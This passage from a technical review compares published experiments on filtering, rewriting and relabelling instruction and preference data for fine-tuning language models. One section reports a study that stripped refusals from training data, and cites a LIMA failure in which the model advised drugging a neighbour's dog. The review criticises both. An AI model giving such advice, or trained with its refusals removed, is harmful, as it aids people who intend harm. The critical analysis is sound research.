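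The method can be used without knowing which instructions a worker followed. But Anthropic kept the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separate in HH-RLHF, so developers can train a reward model on each and decide how to weight the two.

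## Experiments on filtering and rewriting instruction data

Cleaning an instruction dataset means removing poor records or rewriting their answers, since an instruction record has no label to flip. To test a filter properly, researchers need to train the same model separately on the raw data, the filtered data and a random sample as large as the filtered set. Without the random sample, they can't tell whether the model improved because the bad records were removed or because it trained on fewer records. The experiments that made small, selected datasets popular in 2023 mostly compared one dataset with another, which is a weaker test.

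### Guanaco and the top-ranked OpenAssistant replies

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train large models with less memory. The method compresses a model's weights to four bits each, freezes them and trains a small set of added weights instead. This cut the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, so the researchers could train more than 1,000 models and compare eight instruction datasets.

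Dettmers and colleagues made their Guanaco models by training LLaMA models on about 9,000 OpenAssistant conversations. To build each conversation, they took the reply that volunteers ranked highest at each step of a conversation tree. They compared Guanaco with models trained on 450,000 records from FLAN v2, a collection of older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. They also trained models on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 records that a Stanford team generated with an OpenAI model.

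For 80 prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's and scored both out of ten. The chat scores below are percentages of ChatGPT's score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Training data | Chat, 13B model | MMLU, 13B model | Chat, 65B model | MMLU, 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | – | 46.9 | – | 63.4 |
| Top OpenAssistant replies (Guanaco) | 90.4% | 46.4 | 99.3% | 62.2 |
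| Alpaca | 69.4% | 47.8 | 70.7% | 62.5 |
| Chosen answers from HH-RLHF | 62.5% | 44.6 | – | 60.1 |
| FLAN v2 | 47.0% | 51.4 | 48.4% | 63.9 |

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a dataset has to suit the task and that data quality matters far more than size. The table supports the first conclusion better, because FLAN v2 gave the best exam results. The experiment also can't show what the volunteers' rankings contributed, because nobody trained a Guanaco model on randomly chosen OpenAssistant replies for comparison.

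The judging was not very reliable either. On individual prompts, GPT-4 agreed only weakly with the majority of human raters (a kappa of 0.25). The human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco model third out of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets, including OpenAssistant and Dolly, and on two mixtures. One mixture combined four human-written sets: FLAN v2, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a set of worked reasoning examples. The other added three sets with answers from OpenAI's models.

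The chat column below gives the percentage of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. "Toxic" is the share of toxic outputs when prompts invited hate speech, and "truthful" is the share of answers that were both true and informative on questions about common misconceptions.

| Training data | MMLU | School maths | Programming | Chat | Toxic | Truthful |
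|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – | 82.6 | 23.6 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 78.9 | 32.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 58.1 | 39.8 |
| ShareGPT (chats that users shared) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Human-written mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 32.1 |
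| Mixture with GPT answers | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 0.1 | 41.6 |

No dataset was best at everything. Dolly and OpenAssistant gave similar results on the exam, maths and programming, but OpenAssistant's chat score was four times as high. Longer answers probably explain part of this gap. Across the 13B models, the chat score correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and OpenAssistant's answers average 213 tokens against Dolly's 91. OpenAssistant also had an advantage because 188 of the 805 chat prompts came from its own evaluation set.

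Wang and colleagues found a case where GPT-4's preferences were misleading, though they doubt that it judges answers by length alone. GPT-4 favoured a 7B model trained on the mixture with GPT answers over a 65B model trained on the human-written mixture. When expert raters marked whether each answer was acceptable, the 65B model did better. Most of the later cleaning experiments relied on this kind of LLM judge, so longer answers could have scored higher without being better.

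### LIMA's 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65B LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They picked the Reddit examples by hand because popular replies there are often jokes or trolling.

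Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on all of Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that later tuning mostly teaches it a format. Wang and colleagues' results complicate this, because training only on worked reasoning examples raised the maths score from 14.5 to 40.0.

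LIMA's most useful result for data cleaning comes from a smaller experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained one 7B model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of both models' answers from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not raise the score further.

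The comparison of raw and cleaned text by unpaid writers is fair, but the filter combined several criteria. It required a score of at least ten from the site's users, a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, no first-person phrasing and no mention of other answers. The half-point gain could therefore come from style and length as much as from accuracy.

### Scoring records with an LLM judge

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 records that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models on the full set, the filtered set and a random sample of the same size as the filtered set.

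GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers to those of both alternatives across four sets of prompts. Three people also compared the 13B models trained on the filtered and full data. By majority vote, the filtered model won on 63 of 160 prompts, lost on 33 and tied on 64. The benchmark differences were much smaller, as the results for the 7B model show.

| Test | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
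|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BBH) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| Exam (MMLU) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The model trained on filtered data beat the one trained on randomly selected data by just one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model trained on all the data still did best on MMLU. The filter's clearest benefit was cutting training time from 80 minutes to 14, with little loss on benchmarks and better chat performance.

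The threshold made a big difference. A model trained on the roughly 39,000 records rated 4.0 or higher was about as good as one trained on the full data. The strict filter also changed the mix of subjects, removing 88% of the coding records compared with 82% of all records. Chen and colleagues blame this for the weaker coding answers of the model trained on the strictly filtered data.

Alpaca's answers are machine-written, but Chen and colleagues also applied the filter to Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote. It kept 2,996 of about 15,000 records. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on these to one trained on all of Dolly, and the 13B version beat models trained on the full set and on a random sample of 3,000 records on all four benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that an LLM judge can usefully filter a crowdsourced instruction dataset. A correct but plain answer could easily score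 4 and be removed, so the four-fifths of Dolly that the filter rejected aren't necessarily wrong.

### Filtering by confidence, then correcting

An LLM judge can give a high mark to a wrong answer that reads well. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller of Cleanlab, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 gave both a wrong answer and the right answer to the same question 4 out of 5. The paper's method, CLEAR, instead estimates a model's confidence that the recorded answer is good, and it can correct records as well as remove them.

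One of their examples is a reading-comprehension record with a passage, a question and a wrong answer. CLEAR handles it in four steps:

1. The model that is about to be trained writes several answers of its own. The software measures how well they agree in meaning with the recorded answer, and also asks the model directly how sure it is that the recorded answer is right. The combined confidence is 0.41.
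2. The cut-off is the median confidence for the dataset. This record falls below it, so the first round of training leaves it out.
3. After training on the remaining half, the model answers the question again.
4. The original, untrained model compares the two answers and prefers the new one with a confidence of 0.82. This exceeds the required 0.8, so the new answer replaces the old one and the record joins the second round of training.

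In another record, the original answer had a confidence of 0.03, but the confidence that the new answer was better was only 0.21. CLEAR dropped that record because a doubtful correction could do as much harm as the original mistake.

Chen and Mueller tested CLEAR on two reading-comprehension datasets, SQuAD and DROP, and an email classification dataset. People wrote much of this data, including crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions, but Chen and Mueller added the errors themselves. They corrupted 20% of the training records by swapping answers between emails or replacing the answer to a reading question with a random sentence from its passage. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy after training on each version of the data.

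| Training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, 20% damaged | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Half with the highest LLM-judge scores | 78.4% | 39.7% | 73.0% |
| Half with the highest confidence | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Filtered, then corrected by the trained model | 81.9% | 56.3% | 73.0% |
| Filtered, then corrected by the untrained model | 77.8% | 6.0% | 63.0% |

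Filtering by confidence clearly worked on SQuAD. On DROP, discarding records at random gave more than half the apparent gain that filtering by confidence did. Random discarding shouldn't help, so this suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The LLM judge did slightly better than the confidence score on DROP.

Correction improved results most on the email dataset, but only when the trained model wrote the new answers. The answers in this dataset followed specific rules, which set seven categories and varied the wording with the email's length. An untrained GPT-3.5 hadn't learned these rules, and its corrections reduced accuracy to 6%. Someone who asks a general chatbot to improve a specialised dataset could do similar damage without noticing.

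Random sentences are also easier to detect than the mistakes people make. A Dolly answer with one wrong date would still mostly match the model's own answer. A correct but unusual answer might differ more from the model's, particularly in a language the model handles poorly, so applying CLEAR to Aya's smaller languages would risk removing the records that are hardest to replace.

### Learning to rewrite from experts

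In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) at Huawei tried to keep every record. They gave 6,000 Alpaca records to 17 professional language experts, who set aside 1,088 as unsuitable (many referred to missing input, such as an article). The experts found faults in 46.8% of the rest and rewrote about 2,300. This took 129 person-days, so revising all 52,002 records by hand would have taken years of work.

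Liu and colleagues therefore trained a 6B chat model, ChatGLM2, to turn original records into the experts' revised versions. Training worked best on the 30% of records that the experts had changed most, about 700. The resulting model, CoachLM, rewrote nearly all of Alpaca. The share of answers that ChatGPT rated above 4.5 for accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.9%.

A 7B LLaMA model was trained on each version of the data. PandaLM, a small model built to judge answers, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

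| Training data | 150 prompts from real use | 252 prompts from an older test |
|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| AlpaGasus's filtered records | 49.7% | 55.6% |
| Alpaca with the experts' revisions | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| Alpaca rewritten by CoachLM | 67.7% | 76.0% |

Rewriting looks far better than filtering here, but CoachLM also lengthened the average answer from 44 words to 143. Only 6.7% of the experts' changes to answers mainly corrected factual or arithmetic errors, while 43.7% added explanation, background or other perspectives. CoachLM may therefore have learned to elaborate more than to correct. One evaluator saw it expand on an invented fact as if it were true, and another found its answers to simple sums too detailed.

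Human experts who didn't know which model wrote each answer also preferred the model trained on the rewritten data, but by a smaller margin than in PandaLM's results. The average score they gave rose from 58.6 to 64.3 out of 100.

Much of the improvement probably came from ChatGLM2, which had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues trained two rewriters on all 2,300 expert revisions, the one based on ChatGLM2 raised the win rate on the 150 prompts from 48.0% to 56.7%, while the one based on plain LLaMA raised it only to 49.3%. Relying on a chat model is a serious drawback for researchers who want human writing, because the rewritten dataset is largely the model's work.

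Huawei later used CoachLM to prepare about 40,000 records from real users, and people still checked the results. Liu and colleagues estimate that it made the annotators 15% to 20% more productive. The gain is modest, but the estimate comes from ordinary work and doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

### Selection against random sampling

The success of AlpaGasus and LIMA led researchers to propose many other ways of choosing records. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six that avoid the cost of an outside judge. Each method picked 10,000 records from two large collections, and Xia and colleagues compared the results with those from five random draws of 10,000. One collection, OpenHermes 2.5, has about a million mostly machine-written records. The other, the English part of WildChat, has over 440,000 real conversations in which people wrote the prompts and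 ChatGPT wrote the answers.

The figures below are averages over tests of reasoning, maths, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

| Training data | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6 to 54.0 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 58.5 to 59.6 |
| Best of six methods | 53.5 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Worst of six methods | 47.6 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
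| All records | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

No method was significantly better than random selection, though with so few test scores a small real advantage could have gone undetected. Several methods were worse than the unluckiest random draw. One of them chooses records by "instruction-following difficulty":

difficulty = (model's average surprise at the answer, given the prompt) / (its average surprise at the answer alone)

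A high ratio means that the prompt hardly helps the model predict the answer. The method is meant to find instructions that the model hasn't yet learned to follow, but an answer unrelated to its prompt can also have a high ratio. For example, the method might select OpenAssistant's reply about the painter Bouguereau, which was posted under a question on monopsony. Xia and colleagues also found that short texts distort the ratio and that the method picked very brief instructions.

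Variety seemed to matter more than the quality scores. When Xia and colleagues grouped similar OpenHermes records and took the highest-scoring ones from each group, the weakest method improved by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2. Random sampling preserves variety without this grouping step. Choosing long records from each group worked well for Llama 3 but was not clearly better than random sampling for Qwen2.

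The variation between random draws also casts doubt on smaller experiments. Llama 3's score on the BBH reasoning test varied by 3.9 points depending on which 10,000 OpenHermes records were drawn. AlpaGasus beat its random sample by 1.9 points on the same test. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but a single random control is clearly not enough to establish a gain of that size.

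Xia and colleagues left out LLM judges because scoring a million records would cost too much, so their results don't directly contradict AlpaGasus. Choosing 1% of a large, mostly sound collection is also a different task from removing bad answers from a small one.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a pool of several million records. Random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, but one method, RDS+, beat random selection at every size. RDS+ selects records whose internal representations in a language model are similar to those of examples from the target tasks. Training on 326,000 records chosen this way, about 6% of the pool, scored 50.8, against 50.9 for training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million scored higher than the whole pool. Counting the computing power needed to choose the records, RDS+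 was worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 or more. Dolly, OpenAssistant and Aya each contain fewer records than that, so saving computing power is a poor reason to use RDS+ on datasets of their size.

### Whose answers the experiments cleaned

| Experiment | Writers of the answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's Stack Exchange test | Unpaid forum users | Unfiltered sample of equal size |
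| AlpaGasus on Alpaca | A language model | One sample |
| AlpaGasus on Dolly | Databricks employees | One sample |
| CLEAR | Mixed sources, with artificial errors | One sample |
| CoachLM | A language model | Not needed, as it kept the records |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly language models | Five samples |

Only the Stack Exchange and Dolly tests cleaned ordinary mistakes out of open-ended answers written by people. Both support filtering, but both relied heavily on an LLM judge. Inferring that their results apply to OpenAssistant or Aya is reasonable for plainly bad records, such as Aya's bare extracts, but less so for answers that are merely brief or awkward.

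These experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models may have less to gain. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the mixture with GPT answers raised the MMLU score by 13.3 points for a 7B model but by only 0.5 for a 65B model. If good data adds little to a capable model's exam score, cleaning that data is unlikely to add more, though it could still change the model's style, honesty and safety a great deal.

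### Removing refusals

In *The Poison of Alignment* (2023), Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues treated refusals as a defect. They took conversations from their own chatbot app, filtered out the low-quality ones, added the OpenAssistant records used for Guanaco and removed duplicates. Finally, they removed the refusals, which made up about a third of the remaining data. They argued that refusals give the user no information and that many of the refused requests were harmless.

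They trained a 7B Llama 2 model on the data with and without the refusals.

| Test | Untuned model | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam (MMLU) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Bekbayev and colleagues report improvements of 4% to 33% from removing refusals. The largest was in programming, where the model solved 20 problems instead of 15. Even without refusals in its data, the tuned model did worse than the untuned one on programming and DROP, so something else in the data also hurt performance. They didn't try removing a random third of the records for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing refusals in particular.

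The bigger omission is that the tests don't measure safety. All four cover knowledge and reasoning, and none includes a request that a model should refuse, so Bekbayev and colleagues couldn't see whether the cleaned model had become more willing to help someone commit a crime. They also didn't measure how often the original model refused harmless requests, even though such refusals were part of their case for cleaning the data.

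Other experiments suggest that the loss could be large. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training on OpenAssistant cut a 13B model's toxic outputs from 82.6% to 5.2%. Training on a human-written mixture that was only about 14% OpenAssistant cut them to 76.9%, so diluting the cautious answers seems to have removed nearly all their benefit. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples declined a harmful request in whole or in part. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one failure, a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, and the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

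Tuning on entirely harmless instruction data can also weaken a model's existing safety training, so leaving refusals in the data doesn't guarantee a safe model. A more careful filter would remove refusals of harmless requests and keep justified ones. Telling them apart requires reading the prompt as well as the answer, and checking the result requires testing with both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

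## Experiments on cleaning preference data

In most experiments on preference data, removing doubtful pairs has worked better than flipping their labels. In the best-supported result, removing HH-RLHF pairs whose labels conflicted with several outside reward models raised the scores of all five models tested. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one model scoring another model's answers, so its reliability depends on how accurate those scores are.

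### Fourteen datasets, one model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared preference datasets as released, without cleaning them. They took TÜLU 2 13B, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 datasets. The table gives scores for seven of them on three of the six kinds of test, and the average over all six.

| Preference data | Who or what chose | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
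|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
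| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Site visitors | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Site visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues think this is because HelpSteer's annotators scored qualities such as correctness separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Using UltraFeedback's single overall score for each answer instead of the separate scores lowered the average from 61.0 to 60.3.

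Training on the Arena votes improved instruction following more than training on any other human data, but it greatly reduced safety, as expected given that visitors voted against refusals. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, training on the 2023 votes lowered the safety score about half as much as with DPO, to 79.4.

The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labels, so HH-RLHF may have trailed UltraFeedback because crowdworkers chose less well than GPT-4 or because Anthropic's early models wrote weaker answers. AlpacaFarm, which has both human and GPT-4 preferences, comes closest to separating these explanations. Training on its human labels gave an average score of 56.2 and training on its GPT-4 labels gave 56.9, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels, and both scores are close to the model's starting score of 56.8.

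Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five open datasets pair by pair. In four of them, an outside reward model preferred the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. One of these was UltraFeedback, so this much disagreement with a reward model isn't unique to crowdworkers' labels. They also had a language model rate the prompts, and found that the chosen answers tended to be better when the prompts were better. The language model rated about 35% of HelpSteer's prompts average or worse.

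Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaned mixture of all five datasets, called UltraMix. For the first version, they kept only pairs with a good prompt and a chosen answer that outscored the rejected one, and dropped those whose chosen answer scored low compared with others in its dataset. A Llama model trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, barely more than the 53.96 it averaged with TuluDPO, the largest of the five. It scored lower on coding and instruction following than with TuluDPO, because the filter had removed too many useful requests for information and reasoning problems. After they put back 20,000 pairs, most of them maths and code, the average rose to 56.04, and the mixture was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

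They chose what to put back after seeing the benchmark results, so some of this gain could come from fitting the data to the tests, and some from mixing five sources. Still, the final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tried. The first version upset the balance of subjects, as AlpaGasus's strict filter did.

### Thirteen ways of cleaning

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) presents the first broad comparison of cleaning methods. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 methods in three families. Each method uses a rule to find doubtful pairs, then removes or flips them.

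| Family | Pairs the method treats as doubtful | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | GPT-4o scores both answers out of ten, and the rejected one scores higher | Remove or flip |
| Reward models | The chosen answer has the smallest average lead, according to eight models trained on the same dataset | Remove or flip |
| Reward models | All six models in a committee of public reward models prefer the rejected answer | Remove or flip |
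| Reward models | At least four of the six prefer the rejected answer | Remove or flip |
| Heuristics | The prompt has few topic tags | Remove |
| Heuristics | The prompt's tags already appear among the selected prompts | Remove |
| Heuristics | The prompt makes the chosen answer very easy to predict, or doesn't help predict it at all | Remove |
| Heuristics | The chosen answer has a low instruction-following difficulty compared with the rejected one | Remove or flip |

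The eight-model method is Wang and colleagues' reward-gap measure, and the committee comes from Yeh and colleagues' study of HH-RLHF. The same difficulty ratio did badly in Xia and colleagues' tests on instruction data.

Yeh and Li applied every method to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (labels from people and language models) and HelpSteer2 (labels from recruited annotators). For each cleaned version they followed the same procedure:

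1. Train Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers.
2. Train it further with DPO on the pairs.
3. Have it answer test prompts, and score the answers with URM, a reward model that took no part in the cleaning.
4. Ask GPT-4o to compare 200 of its answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

The table gives the average URM score. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
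|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
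| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Prompts with most tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Prompts with varied tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

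Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the best score on all four datasets, and no other method beat the uncleaned data on all of them. It also took little compute: checking all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF took under six hours on four high-end graphics processors. Using GPT-4o instead would have cost about $350.

Yeh and Li repeated majority removal with four more models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 7B, and the HH-RLHF score rose each time, by 0.66 to 1.42 points. PKU-SafeRLHF also improved with all five models. The changes on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were small, some positive and some negative.

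They also tried seven other training algorithms with Llama 3 8B. Including DPO, majority removal raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The worst failure was contrastive preference optimization (CPO) on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Chowdhury and colleagues' noise-corrected DPO, one of the seven, had worked very well on artificial errors, but without cleaning it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning raised its score on HH-RLHF from 4.240 to 5.390, so cleaning is evidently still useful with a loss that allows for random flips.

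### Why flipping did worse

Five of the rules have both a removal version and a label-flipping version, which allows 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal did better in 16. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had disputed and 50 that it had not. The undisputed pairs usually had a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the disputed pairs had prompts that were hard to answer well, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers to these prompts were generic or invented, so swapping the labels couldn't help. Some of the disputed labels were also correct to begin with.

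The benchmark's procedure probably makes wrongly flipping a preference pair more harmful. Its first step trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so a flip changes both the text the model imitates and the preference it learns.

Flipping had its best results on HH-RLHF. Flipping the pairs where all six reward models scored the rejected answer higher gave a score of 6.842, while removing them gave 6.278. This fits the earlier calculation that flipping beats removal only if about 70% of the flags are correct, since flags on which all six models agree should catch the most obvious mistakes.

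The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF are much harder to explain. Majority removal scored 8.478 and majority flipping 3.179, but removing only the pairs that all six models disputed also lowered the score, to 3.273. Majority removal deletes those same pairs and more, yet it raised the score by a third, whereas deleting the smaller set halved it. Neither bad prompts nor wrong flips can explain that. Yeh and Li report a single run per setting, and the most likely explanation is that training on this dataset can go badly wrong for reasons unrelated to the labels.

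HelpSteer2, with only 8,677 training pairs, has a milder version of the same problem. Removing 10% of the pairs with the reward-gap method lowered the score from 6.509 to 5.657, but removing 20%, 30% or 40% left it between 6.401 and 6.544. When the LLM judge failed on HelpSteer2, the score also fell to 5.657. That failure shows that filtering with a single judge isn't reliably safe, but a drop of that size may partly reflect an unlucky run.

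Yeh and Li have another explanation for the LLM judge's weaker results. They read 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which the judge and the committee disagreed, and found that the two answers were usually of similar quality. If both answers are harmful, the judge still has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, whereas they expect the committee's mixed votes to get the pair removed. But removal takes at least four of the six votes. If the votes were independent coin tosses, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a judge that guesses. The committee's advantage more likely comes from being right more often when one answer really is better.

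### How far to trust the scores

None of the four datasets has verified labels, so Yeh and Li couldn't count how many flags were correct. They judged each method by the model it produced, which makes the choice of scoring model very important.

URM is less independent of the committee than it seems. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. By their account, URM is in the same family as at least four of the six committee members. When a committee removes data that related models score poorly, a model trained on the remaining data will tend to score highly with those related models, whether or not its answers are better.

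Other checks suggest that this doesn't fully explain the results. Yeh and Li scored the answers again with OffsetBias, a reward model that Liu and colleagues don't place in that family, and majority removal came first on all four datasets. GPT-4o judged the cleaned HH-RLHF model at least as good as the uncleaned one on 70.5% of prompts, and human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 50.

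GPT-4o's percentages count ties as successes, so two equally good models would each score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, the HH-RLHF model trained on the LLM judge's flipped labels reached 57%, although its URM score had fallen. The two measures also contradicted each other in the CPO failure on HelpSteer2, where GPT-4o rated the cleaned model at least as good on 70.5% of prompts, while URM scored it far lower.

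A more important problem is that Yeh and Li didn't report a control trained on a random subset of each dataset. Their own results suggest that a smaller dataset may be enough to raise the score. The two tag methods keep only 6,000 prompts, under 4% of HH-RLHF, and choose them without using the answers or labels, yet they scored 6.720 and 6.770, ahead of every method except three of the committee's. Some of the improvement from 6.001 to 7.287 could therefore be unrelated to wrong labels.

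PrefCleanBench includes no dataset made by volunteers, so applying its findings on majority removal to OpenAssistant's rankings involves a guess. The guess is reasonable for plainly bad replies. It is riskier elsewhere, because OpenAssistant's volunteers compared human-written replies, and a committee trained on machine-written answers may score the better reply lower merely because it is informal or short.

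### Adding mistakes on purpose

Researchers can get round the lack of verified labels by creating the errors themselves. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated this for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. A small language model wrote the answers, and a large reward model defined the correct label for each comparison. The researchers labelled the comparisons with a chosen noise rate, trained the small model on them with DPO, and used the large reward model to judge whether it had improved.

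When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the model it started from more than half the time. If HH-RLHF's noise rate is near 25%, as several estimates suggest, this simulation predicts a modest gain from cleaning it and a much larger gain from cleaning a dataset with noise near 40%.

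Gao and colleagues compared random label flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on pairs with closely matched answers. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. Their filter removed pairs whose answers the reward model scored almost equally, without checking whether the label agreed with the scores. This worked well for errors on closely matched pairs, even when it deleted more than half the data, but it did nothing for random flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs. A stricter filter left too few pairs and made results worse. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point didn't help with any kind of noise.

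The finding that filtering can't fix random flips applies only to filters of this type. A committee that flags labels contradicting its own scores should detect a random flip most easily when one answer is clearly better.

Cho and colleagues ran a similar test on PLC-DPO, their method that treats each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. It compares the model's score gap for each pair with the recent average. A gap well above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one well below as evidence that it is flipped, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. Training begins as ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections once the gaps become informative.

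The experiment compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped at random to a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. The table shows win rates as percentages.

| Labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| Best of four other methods | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 38.8 |

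The test has only 80 prompts, which may be why PLC-DPO did better with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%. The large gap between the first two rows and the third is less likely to be due to chance.

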